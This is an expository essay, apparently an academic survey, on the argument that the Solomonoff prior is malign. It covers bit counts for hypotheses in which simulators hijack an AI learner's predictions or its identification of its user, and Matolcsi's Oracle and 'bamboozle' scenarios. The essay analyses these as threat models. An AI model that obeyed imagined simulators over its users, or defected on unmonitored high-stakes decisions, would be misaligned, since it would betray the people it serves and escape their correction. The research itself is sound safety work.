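One obstacle is that a rule that samples a cell from the first step onwards collects a long stretch of data from before any life existed to control it. Xu replies that the intended hypothesis also needs a starting time, since the camera didn't start recording at the beginning of the universe, and that a program can name an enormous number very briefly. The simulators can wait for whichever late date is shortest to write, whereas the camera's date is fixed. Wyeth reports that Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, worries that specifying very late times may still make the program too long. The program might avoid this by starting to read when a certain short pattern appears, one that would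 hardly ever occur naturally. The inhabitants could then take as long as they liked to produce it.

A deeper objection is that the inhabitants can't know which output channel is real. In the usual definition, a Turing machine computes on work tapes and writes its results on a separate output tape. The universe and its inhabitants exist on the work tapes, and nothing on the output tape ever affects them, so they have no evidence about what the machine writes. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally short machine that writes a 0. A machine with ten states, two work tapes and an input tape has 80 instructions about output, and if each one can be "write 0", "write 1" or "write nothing", there are 3^80 possibilities. Guessing the right one takes about 127 bits, and intelligence doesn't improve the odds. A cell that looks special from inside, such as the first one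 alive, may have no special role in the output instructions.

Christiano replies that the real camera's data also has to be picked out by chance. A description of a universe can be extended with many different rules for reading data from it. Most of these output rules produce garbage, and a minute fraction happen to read the memory of one robot on Earth. The people who built that robot did not consider which rules would read it. A civilisation that does consider this can write its data in the most energetic events in its universe, in clumps of matter the size of stars, and on a quadrillion cameras. It will never learn whether this worked, but it only has to be read by more output rules than the robot is. For illustration, Christiano supposes that one rule in 2^1000 reads the robot's camera and one in 2^600 reads the most energetic events, a difference of 400 bits.

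Those figures are invented, and he concedes that the robot has two advantages. It exists earlier in history and in a world where less is going on, so a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read from it" finds the robot more easily. He considers both advantages small. His comparison is the right one, since the simulators only need better odds than the camera, not good odds in absolute terms. But premise 4 then depends on a ratio that nobody has estimated for any actual laws of physics.

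### Premise 5: its total description is no longer than the intended hypothesis's

The toy totals of 300 and 290 bits can now be split into items. The last column changes one number.

| Item, in bits | Intended hypothesis | Malign hypothesis | Malign, dearer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of the universe that the program runs | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Bridge rule or channel | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Choice of target | none | 110 | 130 |
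| Total | 300 | 290 | 310 |
| Odds, malign to intended | | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |

The malign program runs a universe that takes 20 more bits to specify than ours. The intended hypothesis needs 200 bits for its bridge rule, while the malign program needs only 170, with 60 for a channel that the simulators chose because it is easy to specify and 110 for the target. This saves 30 bits, so after the extra 20 for physics, the malign program is 10 bits shorter overall.

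The target needs an entry because the simulators want to influence many learners. If they divide their effort equally among 2^110 (about 10^33) data streams, specifying which stream this learner sees takes 110 bits. Our physics has no separate entry because the simulators found our universe by their own research.

It is the price of the target that decides the contest. A direct description of the learner's stream costs 300 bits, for physics and bridge rule together. If the simulators scattered their effort over all possible streams in proportion to the prior, they too would need 300 bits to reach this one, and the malign total would be 120 + 60 + 300 = 480. They do better by aiming only at decision makers they care about. If this saves s bits, then

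malign total = 480 − s

The malign hypothesis is shorter than the intended one only if s is greater than 180, the combined description length of the simulators' universe and channel. In the table's second column s is 190, which favors the malign hypothesis, and in the last column it is 170, which favors the intended one by the same odds.

Several things contribute to s. A Cartesian learner's hypotheses may read observations off the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, and the intended hypothesis needs bits to rule these out. According to Wyeth, simulators avoid most of the bits needed to describe the learner's location, because they restrict themselves to planets with life. They can also select among inhabited planets. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours any given group of simulators, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and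 that one decision in 1,000 is important, which saves 10 more. In one of Christiano's examples, only one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, and skipping the others saves about 50 bits.

Xu also gives a much larger estimate, that the facts "we are using this prior, in this version, for an important decision" amount to at least a megabyte of information, far more than the 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with life. He admits that this reasoning may be backwards. The amount of information in some data isn't the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the intended hypothesis doesn't have to specify those facts if they follow from physics and a location. The guesses for s therefore range from a few dozen bits to millions, and the toy example needs 180 bits.

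Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, made a comparison that doesn't need the malign program to be shorter at all. Wyeth quotes it, and calls the learner's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Write K(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a when b is already given. Dai lets both universes have the same laws of physics, P, and different initial conditions, IC. A pointer, Ptr, says where in the universe the learner is. The two lengths are

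real learner: K(P) + K(IC of Predictoria | P) + K(Ptr to the learner | ...)

simulated learner: K(P) + K(IC of Adversaria | P) + K(Ptr to a simulation | ...)

K(P) cancels. The program doesn't have to specify the simulators or their technology, because they develop from Adversaria's initial conditions, much as humans developed from ours. If the remaining terms are about equal, one simulation weighs about as much as the original. But Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations, which Dai imagines as full-scale physical replicas with hidden nanobots for tampering. A pointer can land in any of them, so together they outweigh the original by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits. Dai notes that this requires civilisations like Adversaria's to be not much rarer than civilisations like ours, although the number of replicas can offset some rarity.

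One objection to premise 5 is that a malign program, which predicts correctly for N bits and then gives false predictions, seems bound to be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu answers that the program describes a universe whose inhabitants decide to give the false predictions, so no line of the program contains that decision.

The more serious objection is that a harmless program could make the same saving without a civilisation. It could run many universes, search them for data streams that somebody relies on for important decisions, and output one of those. In an exchange with Christiano, one critic roughly estimated the bits each route needs. For the simulators, he allowed 18 bits for life to emerge, 18 for the output to start no earlier than life does, 40 for the simulators to guess the channel correctly, 15 for them to decide to send the right kind of data, and 5 for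 them to decide to betray the learner later. That makes 96 bits, against 30 for the direct search. He gave wide ranges for most of these, and later lowered the 40 to 25. For a value learner, the direct search would amount to an intended hypothesis with a short bridge rule, since the universe it reads from contains the real user. A lead of 66 bits would leave the simulators with almost none of the weight in the prior.

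Christiano doubts that the program for the direct search is so short. It has to define "important" and "the universal prior" in the raw terms of a programming language, and he thinks programs for the simplest universes are shorter than most programs that can run other programs. He also argues that any such search has a simpler variant that a civilisation can exploit. For example, the program could look for the sequence that occurs most often instead of a data stream that matters to someone, and the simulators could make theirs the most common. He finds the critic's last two items, which imply that only one civilisation in a million tries, surprisingly pessimistic but not indefensible.

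The two were arguing over a few dozen bits, with no agreed way to count them. Changing the programming language could shift the balance by as much. Premise 5 is plausible if it claims only that a malign hypothesis comes out ahead for some language and some learner. There is much less support for the stronger claim that this holds for most learners.

### Kosoy's three conditions

Xu calls the Solomonoff prior very strange and thinks the problem may not matter in practice, because the prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy disagrees. In her review, which also contains the story of the Holy One, she argues that any sufficiently powerful AI faces the threat under three conditions:

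1. It favours simple explanations.
2. Its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions, which makes it a Cartesian learner.
3. It has enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology, the Holy One's study of simple universes and their civilisations.

The second condition brings in bridge rules, and malign hypotheses gain weight because they need fewer bits to specify them. The third makes the argument depend on the learner's own reasoning. A learner of limited power can't run a program that contains a universe, but it can reason about such universes in general terms and estimate what their inhabitants would do. Neither the learner nor those inhabitants need to compute the prior exactly, so the objection to premise 3 has less force against Kosoy's version.

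She thinks designers cannot safely remove the first or third condition, which leaves only the second. Every powerful learner needs some preference for simplicity, and a learner that is safe only because it can't work out metacosmology stops being safe when it improves. A commenter suggested that an AI could refuse any plan about which its motivations conflict, then look for a better plan or stop and ask its supervisor. Kosoy replied that an AI that pauses at every tiny conflict will pause constantly. She said that if it tolerates some conflict, the malign hypotheses will win, because from a Cartesian perspective they are astronomically more likely and account for many bits that the true hypothesis doesn't explain. The commenter answered that it was hard to imagine believing any metacosmological argument with more than 95 per cent confidence.

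Kosoy's reply relies on premise 5 holding with a very large s, but she doesn't calculate s. The three conditions are also sufficient only if metacosmology gives the answer she expects. If the learner worked out that civilisations in simple universes hardly ever run such simulations, it would have no simulators to obey. Premises 1 and 2 are still needed, as facts for the learner to discover. Kosoy describes her review as an informal picture and leaves the formal analysis for later.

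### What the attacking universe must satisfy

Wyeth had held that a learner with the universal prior was simply reasoning correctly, so that there was no attack to speak of. He changed his mind partly because such a learner doesn't expect to be running on a computer. It is surprised to find itself inside a robot, and the surprise gives malign hypotheses something to explain. But he lists a good many requirements for Adversaria:

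- It must be computationally simple.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to specify intelligence explicitly, it would be shorter to point straight at the learner.
- Life must probably evolve fairly quickly, because of Demski's worry about late times.
- The inhabitants must care very much about influencing other universes.
- They must have a great deal of computing power to spare.
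- They may have to coordinate with other universes that are attempting the same thing.

The argument also requires Predictoria to be computable. It should preferably be simple too, because Adversaria would otherwise need far more simulations to include it. The learner must be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

Coordination matters because rival universes could cancel each other out. If a hundred universes push the same decision in different directions, each may conclude that the effort is pointless. Xu suggests that one universe could dominate, since weight falls steeply with length. If a hundred universes do have equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise do nothing. Their combined weight would then equal that of a single universe that always acts, and each would expect a hundredth of the gains. Christiano thinks that such civilisations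 would reach a bargain early. Wyeth is less sure, because bargaining without contact requires each party to predict the others, and beings in computable universes may find it hard to reason about one another.

He concludes that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", although even an Adversaria that meets every requirement doesn't drastically outweigh the alternatives. He would guess that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

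### What an identification hijack needs

An identification hijack involves no false prediction, and this changes what the simulators require of the five premises.

Premises 1 and 2 remain, but an identification hijack removes one reason for the simulators to hold back. Some civilisations might believe that their universe keeps running only while its output matches a learner's data. They would see a false prediction as suicide and vote against it. An identification hijack avoids this risk because the output still matches the data.

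Premise 3 becomes easier to satisfy because the simulators don't have to work out which false prediction would benefit them, or when to make it. It also becomes harder, because they have to understand the identification rule and keep predicting the learner's observations correctly for as long as they want influence. In a prediction hijack, they need to predict correctly only until they make the false prediction. Xu admits that if the data depends on very precise historical detail, the simulation could require much more computation.

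Premise 4 is still necessary, because the data has to reach the learner through some channel. The total in premise 5 gets slightly smaller because, as Wyeth observes, a complete hypothesis about a prediction hijack must also specify the moment of intervention, and an identification hijack has no such moment. The malign hypothesis doesn't have to be the shorter one. At 310 bits it holds about a thousandth of the posterior, and the learner would still give up anything its user values at less than 1/1,024 of the utility scale if doing so raised the forged agent's utility from 0 to 1.

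Rival simulators don't need to coordinate. In a prediction hijack, a hundred groups that each predict a different event at midnight split the learner's belief, but in an identification hijack, the learner adds up the wishes of all the forged agents, weighted by the posterior. If there are a hundred malign hypotheses of 290 bits each, the user's wishes get one part in 102,401 of the total weight. Forged agents with opposite wishes cancel out, but the learner still looks for whatever suits the rest.

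Dai's trillion replicas are less useful to these simulators than they seem. A faithful copy of the user has the user's real wishes, so a replica in which the learner serves that copy adds weight in favor of those wishes. The replicas help the simulators only if they alter the copies, or if the identification rule picks out the simulators instead of the copies. The rules "whatever causes the keystrokes" and "whoever could have stopped the AI from existing" may both do this.

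## Whether the learner is being attacked or reasoning correctly

Suppose the count of bits favours the simulators. The learner then believes it is probably in a simulation because that hypothesis fits its data and takes few bits to describe, which are the only grounds it has for believing anything. Calling this an attack implies that the learner has made a mistake, and Cole Wyeth used to think it hadn't.

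### The case that nobody is deceived

Wyeth earlier saw two possibilities and considered both harmless. If the evidence favours a simulation whose makers intend to interfere, the learner is right to expect interference, and people should expect it too. If the evidence doesn't favour this, a learner that weighs evidence properly won't believe it. *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI* (Wyeth, 2025) defends the second possibility. AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent, which uses the universal prior to choose its actions. Wyeth thought the hypothesis of being simulated would only incur a complexity penalty, because it explains the same camera pixels as ordinary physics but must also describe a civilisation that runs a copy of the camera.

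David Matolcsi makes a case that hardly depends on the universal prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024), he imagines humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. The government asks the Oracle how likely the President is to approve, looking back in ten years, of how humanity handled the crisis, first if it goes to war and then if it gives in. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the demands are unjust, so war looks better. But the Oracle also knows Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that a mind is probably in a simulation if civilisations run many simulations of minds like it. The Oracle reasons as follows.

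1. An Oracle making a momentous prediction is cheap to simulate, because the simulators need to compute only the Oracle and what it observes. (Matolcsi calls this a solipsist simulation.) There could be millions of these for every real decision of the kind, so the Oracle is probably in one.
2. A natural reason to run such simulations is to influence real Oracles that reason in this way.
3. Judging by the civilisations likely to arise across many universes, the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's.
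4. The simulators will therefore show a disapproving President to an Oracle that favours war, and an approving one to an Oracle that favours giving in.

The Oracle answers that giving in is more likely to win the President's approval, and humanity loses the territory. Matolcsi adds that all possible simulators would like people to hand power to an AI that estimates what simulators want and serves them. A value learner is already such an AI if its identification rule picks out the simulators.

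The universal prior enters only because the universe may be infinite. Infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones can't be compared by counting, so the Oracle needs some way to weigh them. The universal prior gives more weight to a moment when its universe, and its place in that universe, can be described briefly. Simulators can then rely on a location that is easy to describe instead of on large numbers of simulations. Matolcsi finds this weighting very odd. He quotes a friend who said that when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, it must have greatly benefited our souls, since a conspicuous event nearby makes our experiences easier to point to. He thinks the long disputes about output channels and uncomputability are mostly irrelevant, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations.

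This strengthens the view that nobody is deceived, because the Oracle relies on an argument that many careful people accept. It also makes the conclusion less certain. A commenter on the post objected that such reasoning is too informal and that intuition easily gets these weights wrong. The same commenter welcomed the post for showing that the original argument never rested on reliable calculations either.

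A reader raised a separate objection to step 3 with Wyeth, arguing that simulators could have any values, so being in a simulation gives no information about what they want. Wyeth answered that if only one universe like Adversaria exists, the learner will predict that universe's values, though perhaps with difficulty. If there are many, their values may still have enough in common to push the learner in one direction.

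### Whether it matters in practice

Matolcsi doubts that his argument will matter in practice any time soon, because truthful Oracles are hard to build, and dangerous to rely on, for more ordinary reasons. Charlie Steiner's 2022 LessWrong post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal*, reaches a similar verdict. A commenter who cites Steiner's comparison of the two kinds of hypothesis argues that the effect becomes much weaker if the learner can be copied at will. With enough copies, picking out the user within a universe takes hardly more bits than picking out the universe itself. Real copies that receive the same data add weight to the intended hypothesis, just as Dai's replicas add weight to the malign one. In the toy pair, 1,024 real copies, each as easy to point to as the first, would close the ten-bit gap.

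Christiano, who started the debate, also told Kosoy that he thought the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He argued that a system that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly, since it could have used the same power to be that smart. Kosoy replied that the AI only infers what the attackers would do, without running them, and so wastes nothing. Christiano agreed that this was better, but still thought it a poor way to learn about the world, because the AI could learn directly whatever those minds had learned.

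His argument applies best to systems that search through programs by running them, which Kosoy's version of the threat doesn't require.

### The learner that is surprised to be a robot

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, especially with Sam Eisenstat, whose explanation of the argument convinced him to take it seriously. A learner with the universal prior has no built-in expectation that anything computes it. People know better, since anything that makes inferences about our universe is presumably part of it and has to run on something. The learner therefore treats the fact that something computes it as a remarkable coincidence, though it should hardly be surprised, and malign hypotheses gain weight by explaining that coincidence.

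The earlier table of bits can illustrate the size of the effect. The intended hypothesis needed 300 bits, including 200 for the bridge rule, and the malign one needed 290. Suppose 100 of those 200 bits only specify that the observations reach a computer that somebody built, rather than a cloud of dust. If the learner took this for granted, the intended hypothesis would need only 200 bits. The malign hypothesis would still need about 290, because its simulators aim only at decision makers anyway. The odds would change from 1,024 to 1 for the malign hypothesis to about 2^90 to 1 against it.

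Wyeth compares the malign-prior argument to an argument for intelligent design that a Cartesian dualist, who believes mind and matter are separate, ought to accept. The dualist reasons that he was unlikely to be a conscious, thinking being rather than a rock. Perhaps another such being, God, created the universe and takes a personal interest in him because they are alike. The dualist should then work out what God wants and do it, or God might overturn the natural order to punish him. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists", and notes that Descartes did try to argue something similar. Someone who regards minds as physical processes isn't persuaded, because only thinking things ever ask why they are not rocks. Neither the dualist nor the learner can give that answer.

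This answers Wyeth's earlier view. The learner can give a malign hypothesis high weight without good evidence, because its prior makes a common situation look very unlikely. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) treats the wider problem formally, examining the claim that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about. It focuses on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as what it perceives.

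But Wyeth adds that the exact learner has some reason to be surprised, because it can't run in our universe, where no machine could compute its prior. A robot could use only an approximation, and he isn't sure whether the malign-prior argument applies to approximations. His change of mind therefore matters most for a real machine whose designers copied the prior's assumptions about observers along with its preference for short programs. Such a machine would be wrong to be surprised, since it runs on a computer.

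### The farmer and the milkmaid

Wyeth's earlier view also assumed that if the learner has good reason to believe in the simulators, people have the same reason. Matolcsi imagines a poor farmer protesting as the Oracle's advice hands his planet to the aliens. The farmer argues that simulators who only wanted to influence Oracles would be unlikely to simulate his life in such detail, so he is more likely to live in the real world or in a full simulation made for some other purpose. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has heard him speak.

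The farmer and the Oracle can disagree without either making an error in probability. A solipsist simulation of the Oracle contains no farmer with experiences, so the farmer can rule out every such simulation by noticing that he has experiences. The Oracle can't do this, because it would hear the same sentence in a solipsist simulation as in the real world. If there are a million solipsist simulations for each real Oracle, and the Oracle weights them all equally, it gives odds of a million to one that it is in a solipsist simulation, which the farmer knows is false. Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks he is probably in a solipsist simulation when he is alone at his desk writing about simulations, because simulators might take a special interest in such thoughts, but he puts the probability below one half when he is on the beach.

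Kosoy makes the point with the characters from her story of the Holy One. The Holy One finds the simulation hypothesis convincing, but a milkmaid has less reason to believe it, because attackers have little to gain from her. If the milkmaid did become convinced, it might be by simulators of a different kind. So a user and an AI may both be targets and still not come to the same beliefs. (Kosoy suspects that they would agree if both reasoned as her physicalism prescribes.)

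Kosoy was answering a commenter who had posed a dilemma. If she would believe the attackers' story after enough study of metacosmology, then on reflection she is on their side. If she wouldn't, then neither would a smart general-purpose reasoner, because she is one. The commenter added that if Kosoy could invent a way of reasoning that resists the attack, an AI could invent it too, or read her post.

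Viewpoint dependence answers the first part, because Kosoy and the AI can reasonably disagree from their different positions. The second part is harder to dismiss, because an AI that understands why its position misleads it might correct for this, as a person can learn to distrust a mirage. But the idealised learner weighs a hypothesis only by its length and how well it fits the data, and reading about the problem changes neither. The correction would have to come from some part of the AI that can override its prior, and the two-stage value learner has no such part.

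### Real evidence of simulation

Kosoy suggested to Christiano a case in which it would be completely rational for an AI to believe in simulators and to reason about the world by reasoning about them. Suppose metacosmology explained the precise value of the fine-structure constant, a number (roughly 1/137) that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, by showing that simulators like to simulate universes with that value, rather than that life requires it.

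Correctly predicting the digits of a physical constant would be very strong evidence for a simulation hypothesis. Ten decimal digits carry about 33 bits, so a hypothesis that predicted ten digits would gain a factor of about ten billion over one that had to list them. This evidence would also be available to everybody. The milkmaid doesn't share the Holy One's evidence, which was that she is the Holy One, but both could measure the constant. The prediction needs no bridge rule, because the constant belongs to the laws of physics.

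The case is hypothetical, but it shows that a belief in simulators can be correct. If a designer made an AI incapable of this belief, the AI would be wrong in a world where the belief is true. But even an AI that had found this evidence would not yet have a reason to abandon the people who built it.

### "Am I simulated?" and "whom should I serve?"

A detailed simulation contains a faithful copy of the user, and a learner meant to serve her can serve her there. For example, the Holy One could be certain that Bayaria is a simulation and still help El'Azar.

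Let σ be the learner's probability of being simulated. Let f be the share of that probability that belongs to simulations where a faithful copy of the user exists and the identification rule picks out the copy. The weight that the learner gives to the user's wishes is then

(1 − σ) + σf

If σ is 0.999 and f is one half, the user's weight is 0.001 + 0.4995, or just over one half. If the rule picks the simulators in every simulation, f is zero and the user's weight is 0.001. The learner is equally sure in both cases that it is being simulated, so the difference comes only from the rule.

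In a solipsist simulation there is no user to find. If the rule finds nobody, the designers can have the simulation hypothesis give every action the same score. The hypothesis then can't affect which action scores best, so the learner behaves as if it were false, however probable it is. The danger comes from a rule that always has to find someone, because the simulators may be the only candidates.

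One might argue that the learner ought to serve the simulators. A commenter on Xu's post argued that anyone who wants their values to be right should try to learn the values of agents in many universes and move towards them, and that the universal prior would provide this without extra work. Xu granted that this might be an advantage for a moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants. But the simulators who gain weight in the prior are those who seek influence, and nothing in the malign-prior argument suggests they know more about morality than others. A value learner's designers also built it to help particular people.

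Answering the second question correctly blocks an identification hijack, but not a prediction hijack. A learner that cares only about its real user, or about faithful copies of her, may still obey simulators if it expects them to reward or punish her.

### Counting consequences instead of experiences

Matolcsi thinks the government's main mistake in his story was asking the Oracle for a probability instead of having each possibility weighed by how much the decision matters in it. In the real world, the treaty decides who controls large parts of the universe, but in a simulation run with little compute, it affects only the small region being simulated. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, and the real one affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. The real decision then counts a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together, so the Oracle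 should advise as if it were in the real world.

He would bet the same way. He thinks there is a decent chance he will see a message of thanks from the simulators in the sky when he finishes writing, but he would turn down a $100 bet on it because money is worthless to someone about to be switched off.

Christiano proposed to Kosoy a more general approach, in which an agent has a utility function over what happens in all worlds and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The agent would use induction only to find out how its decision is connected with the things it values. Something like the universal prior would still set the weights of the worlds, but the agent's own experiences would have no special place in the calculation. Christiano thought malign hypotheses may dominate the agent's predictions of its experiences without dominating the things it considers morally valuable.

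The toy table again gives a rough idea of the difference. Specifying the physics takes 100 bits for the real universe and 120 for the simulators' universe. The malign hypothesis overtook the intended one only because it needed fewer bits to locate the learner's data stream. If a world's importance depends on its physics alone, the bits for locating the stream no longer count, and the real universe outweighs the simulators' by 2^20, or about a million to one.

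Christiano's proposal protects an agent that already knows what it values. He thought an agent would be vulnerable again if it got its utility function by induction on its own experiences, for instance by learning what some human wants, whether or not its hypotheses contain bridge rules. A two-stage value learner gets its utility function this way. It has to infer which person is behind its own camera data, and the malign hypothesis has the advantage on questions about that data.

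Weighing by stakes has a weakness too, because simulators can raise the stakes. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) suggests that humanity might one day do this itself. A future civilisation with an AI it can trust would simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI. If an AI took over in one of these simulations but left the humans alive and free on their planet, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed the humans could expect at best a server to run on.

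Suppose an AI that has taken over the real Earth wants only to make paperclips. Sparing the humans costs it one planet if it is in the real world and gains it ten if it is in such a simulation. If p is its probability of being in the simulation, sparing them pays when

10p > 1 − p

which means p > 1/11. The AI doesn't even have to think the simulation more likely than not. Because the reward is in the real universe, the small size of the simulation no longer protects the AI from manipulation. Here the manipulation would save people, but hostile simulators could use the same method on a learner that serves people.

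### Refusing simulators as a policy

A learner might also escape the attack by refusing on principle to give in. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the problem may be more about decision theory than knowledge. Simulators copy a learner only because they expect it to give in. If it never would, they have no reason to copy it, and the hypothesis that they have done so loses its weight. Someone who never pays ransom, in order to make kidnapping pointless, reasons the same way. Kosoy also thought that some decision theories that prevent bargaining between agents with no contact might prevent this attack.

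In the toy pair, if a policy of refusal made the simulators 1,024 times less likely to try, the malign hypothesis would become ten bits longer and the odds would return to even. If the policy made them give up entirely, the malign hypothesis would have no weight.

Another commenter answered that a decision theory needs a model of the situation before it can choose, and that the model comes from the prior. To the learner, a malign hypothesis is just a belief about the world. The learner's world model may suddenly predict that nearly every available action leads to disaster, without any sign that simulators are behind the prediction. An agent can't ignore its beliefs on the grounds that they are part of an attack, because the idea that it is under attack is also a belief. The first commenter appealed to logical counterfactuals, which describe what would be true if an agent's reasoning had a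 different result, but conceded that nobody has formalised them and that he couldn't do so in a comment.

The second commenter is right that the learner needs beliefs, but this doesn't rule out every policy of refusal. In the idealised learner, each hypothesis is a separate program, which the learner could in principle inspect for simulators. But designers would need a reliable test for simulators, which is most of the original problem. Even if the learner can recognise simulators, a refusal policy can still fail. Matolcsi grants that a smart AI might refuse to give in to threats, but his own scheme makes an offer, and an AI has less reason to refuse an offer that leaves it better off. In an identification hijack, the simulators may make neither a threat nor an offer. The learner works for the forged agent because it mistakes that agent for its user, so it sees nothing to refuse.

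### Why simulators can move a causal decision theorist

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action whose effects it expects to be best. It ignores the possibility that other agents have predicted the choice or are making a similar one. A causal decision theorist therefore doesn't make deals with beings it can't affect, and Wyeth thought this would limit the damage. Such an agent acts only on the universe it believes it is in, and if its prior is wrong about which universe that is, experience should correct the prior.

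A reader of his post answered that the agent can still be influenced, even though it never tries to influence anyone in this way itself. Suppose it works out that a typical alien civilisation will run trillions of simulations of it and reward each copy that does what the aliens want. If it concludes that 99.9 per cent of its copies are in such simulations, it should expect obedience to cause a reward, because in a simulation it would. Say the reward is worth R, and obedience costs C if the agent turns out to be in the real world. It obeys whenever

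0.999R > 0.001C

so it would accept any cost below 999 times the reward. Nothing in the calculation depends on a correlation between distant agents. The aliens have changed what the agent believes about its situation, and ordinary cause and effect does the rest.

Wyeth objected that a trillion simulations don't necessarily get a trillion times the weight of one. Under the universal prior, their weight depends on the length of the pointer that specifies which simulation the agent is in. If the pointer needs 40 extra bits, each simulation gets about a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would get, so together they weigh about as much as one. Dai's argument avoided this by assuming that a pointer to any one replica is about as short as a pointer to the original planet.

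Wyeth also noted that the agent learns something whenever a promised reward fails to arrive, but that a threat can stay credible for longer. An agent that obeys every threat never finds out whether the simulators would have carried it out.

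## Whether more data exposes a forged agent

A broken promise counts against the simulators who made it, so a general remedy may be for the learner to watch the world for longer before it acts. Given enough time, perhaps every hypothesis with simulators in it will make some mistake. A theorem Ray Solomonoff published in 1978 supports part of this hope, because it limits how far any hypothesis can mislead the learner about its observations.

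### Solomonoff's error bound

Write μ for the true source, the probability distribution that generates the learner's data, and K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. M is again the universal mixture. At each step, take the probability that M gives to the next bit being 1, subtract the probability that μ gives, and square the difference. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, states the result, which holds up to an added constant:

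Σₙ E[(M(bit n is 1) − μ(bit n is 1))²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ)

Both probabilities take the earlier bits into account, and E is the average over the data that μ might produce. If the true source takes 300 bits to describe, the squared errors add up to at most about 104, apart from the constant, however long the learner runs.

The bound holds because the true source is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. Suppose the world is deterministic and the intended hypothesis takes 300 bits, so it starts with at least 2^(−300) of the total weight. Whenever a bit arrives, the learner discards the hypotheses that predicted the other bit. If it had given the correct bit a probability of one half, it discards half the weight, and the intended hypothesis's share of what remains doubles. If it had given the correct bit a probability of 1 in 1,024, the share grows 1,024-fold, which is ten doublings. A share can't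 exceed 1, so it can double at most 300 times. The learner can therefore be evenly split between the two bits at most 300 times, or favor the wrong bit at odds of 1,023 to 1 at most 30 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that the number of errors on a deterministic sequence is of the order of the sequence's complexity.

If the source is random, the same 300 bits limit the learner's total expected extra log loss, which is at most 300 ln 2 in natural-logarithm units. In those units, the squared error at each step is at most half the expected extra loss at that step, which gives the factor (ln 2)/2.

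The learner uses up its room for error as it goes. Once only the toy pair survives, the intended hypothesis holds 1/1,025 of the weight, and that share can double just over ten times before it reaches 1. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) bounds the errors still to come at this later stage, after the learner has seen part of the sequence. If the malign hypothesis makes a definite false prediction, the intended hypothesis's share jumps from 1/1,025 to 1.

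### Wentworth's argument and its exception

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used this guarantee against the malign-prior argument in a review of Xu's post. He argued that with enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in every computable world. Simulators who want to keep their weight must therefore predict as well as the true hypothesis, which leaves them no freedom to steer the learner. Specialising in worlds where their own data has a short description doesn't help them either. In his view, designers only have to give the learner enough data before asking it for output. Wentworth admitted that nobody can know how much is enough, because the amount depends on an uncomputable constant.

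He also noted that the guarantee covers only computable worlds. The universal prior is uncomputable, so a world that reacts to the learner's output falls outside the guarantee. AIXI faces such a world, since its observations depend on its actions, which depend on its predictions. A forecaster whose published forecasts come true because people believe them is in a similar position. Someone could also defeat the guarantee on purpose by running a copy of the learner and making the opposite of its prediction happen, in which case a program that guessed at random would outperform the learner.

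Wentworth concluded that the prior is malign only in certain environments, such as those with feedback loops or other agents. He expected the problem to disappear once theorists understood how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

Hibbard's first-stage agent nearly meets Wentworth's condition, because it only watches and reports, and nothing in the world responds to it until the report is complete. An ordinary value learner acts from the start, so it falls under the exception. Even for Hibbard's agent, the guarantee covers only the data during the watching stage, not the decisions the second agent makes afterwards.

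### Saving the false prediction

Christiano replied that malign agents can predict correctly almost all the time and defect only on important decisions that get no feedback. The bound allows this because a completely wrong prediction of one bit adds 1 to a sum that may reach 104, whether the bit concerns tomorrow's weather or the safety of handing over a factory. Christiano agreed that the problem would be unimportant if people could get feedback on every important decision and still had time to recover from a catastrophe.

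Recovery is a demanding condition. A reader of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* pointed out that simulators might promise a reward for something irreversible, such as building a copy of another agent or giving up all power. The learner would find out that the promise was false only after it had acted. Leike similarly needs to assume an environment in which the agent can recover from its mistakes in order to prove that a certain type of learning agent loses less and less per step compared with the best policy.

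Christiano also doubted that a better theory of agents that are part of their worlds would remove the problem. He considered replacing the universal prior with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Leike uses reflective oracles to build a class of environments in which agents can learn to predict one another, which addresses the circularity behind Wentworth's exception. Christiano thought a learner with such an oracle would have the same problem with malign hypotheses. The oracle lets the learner represent a world that contains other learners, but doesn't provide the missing feedback.

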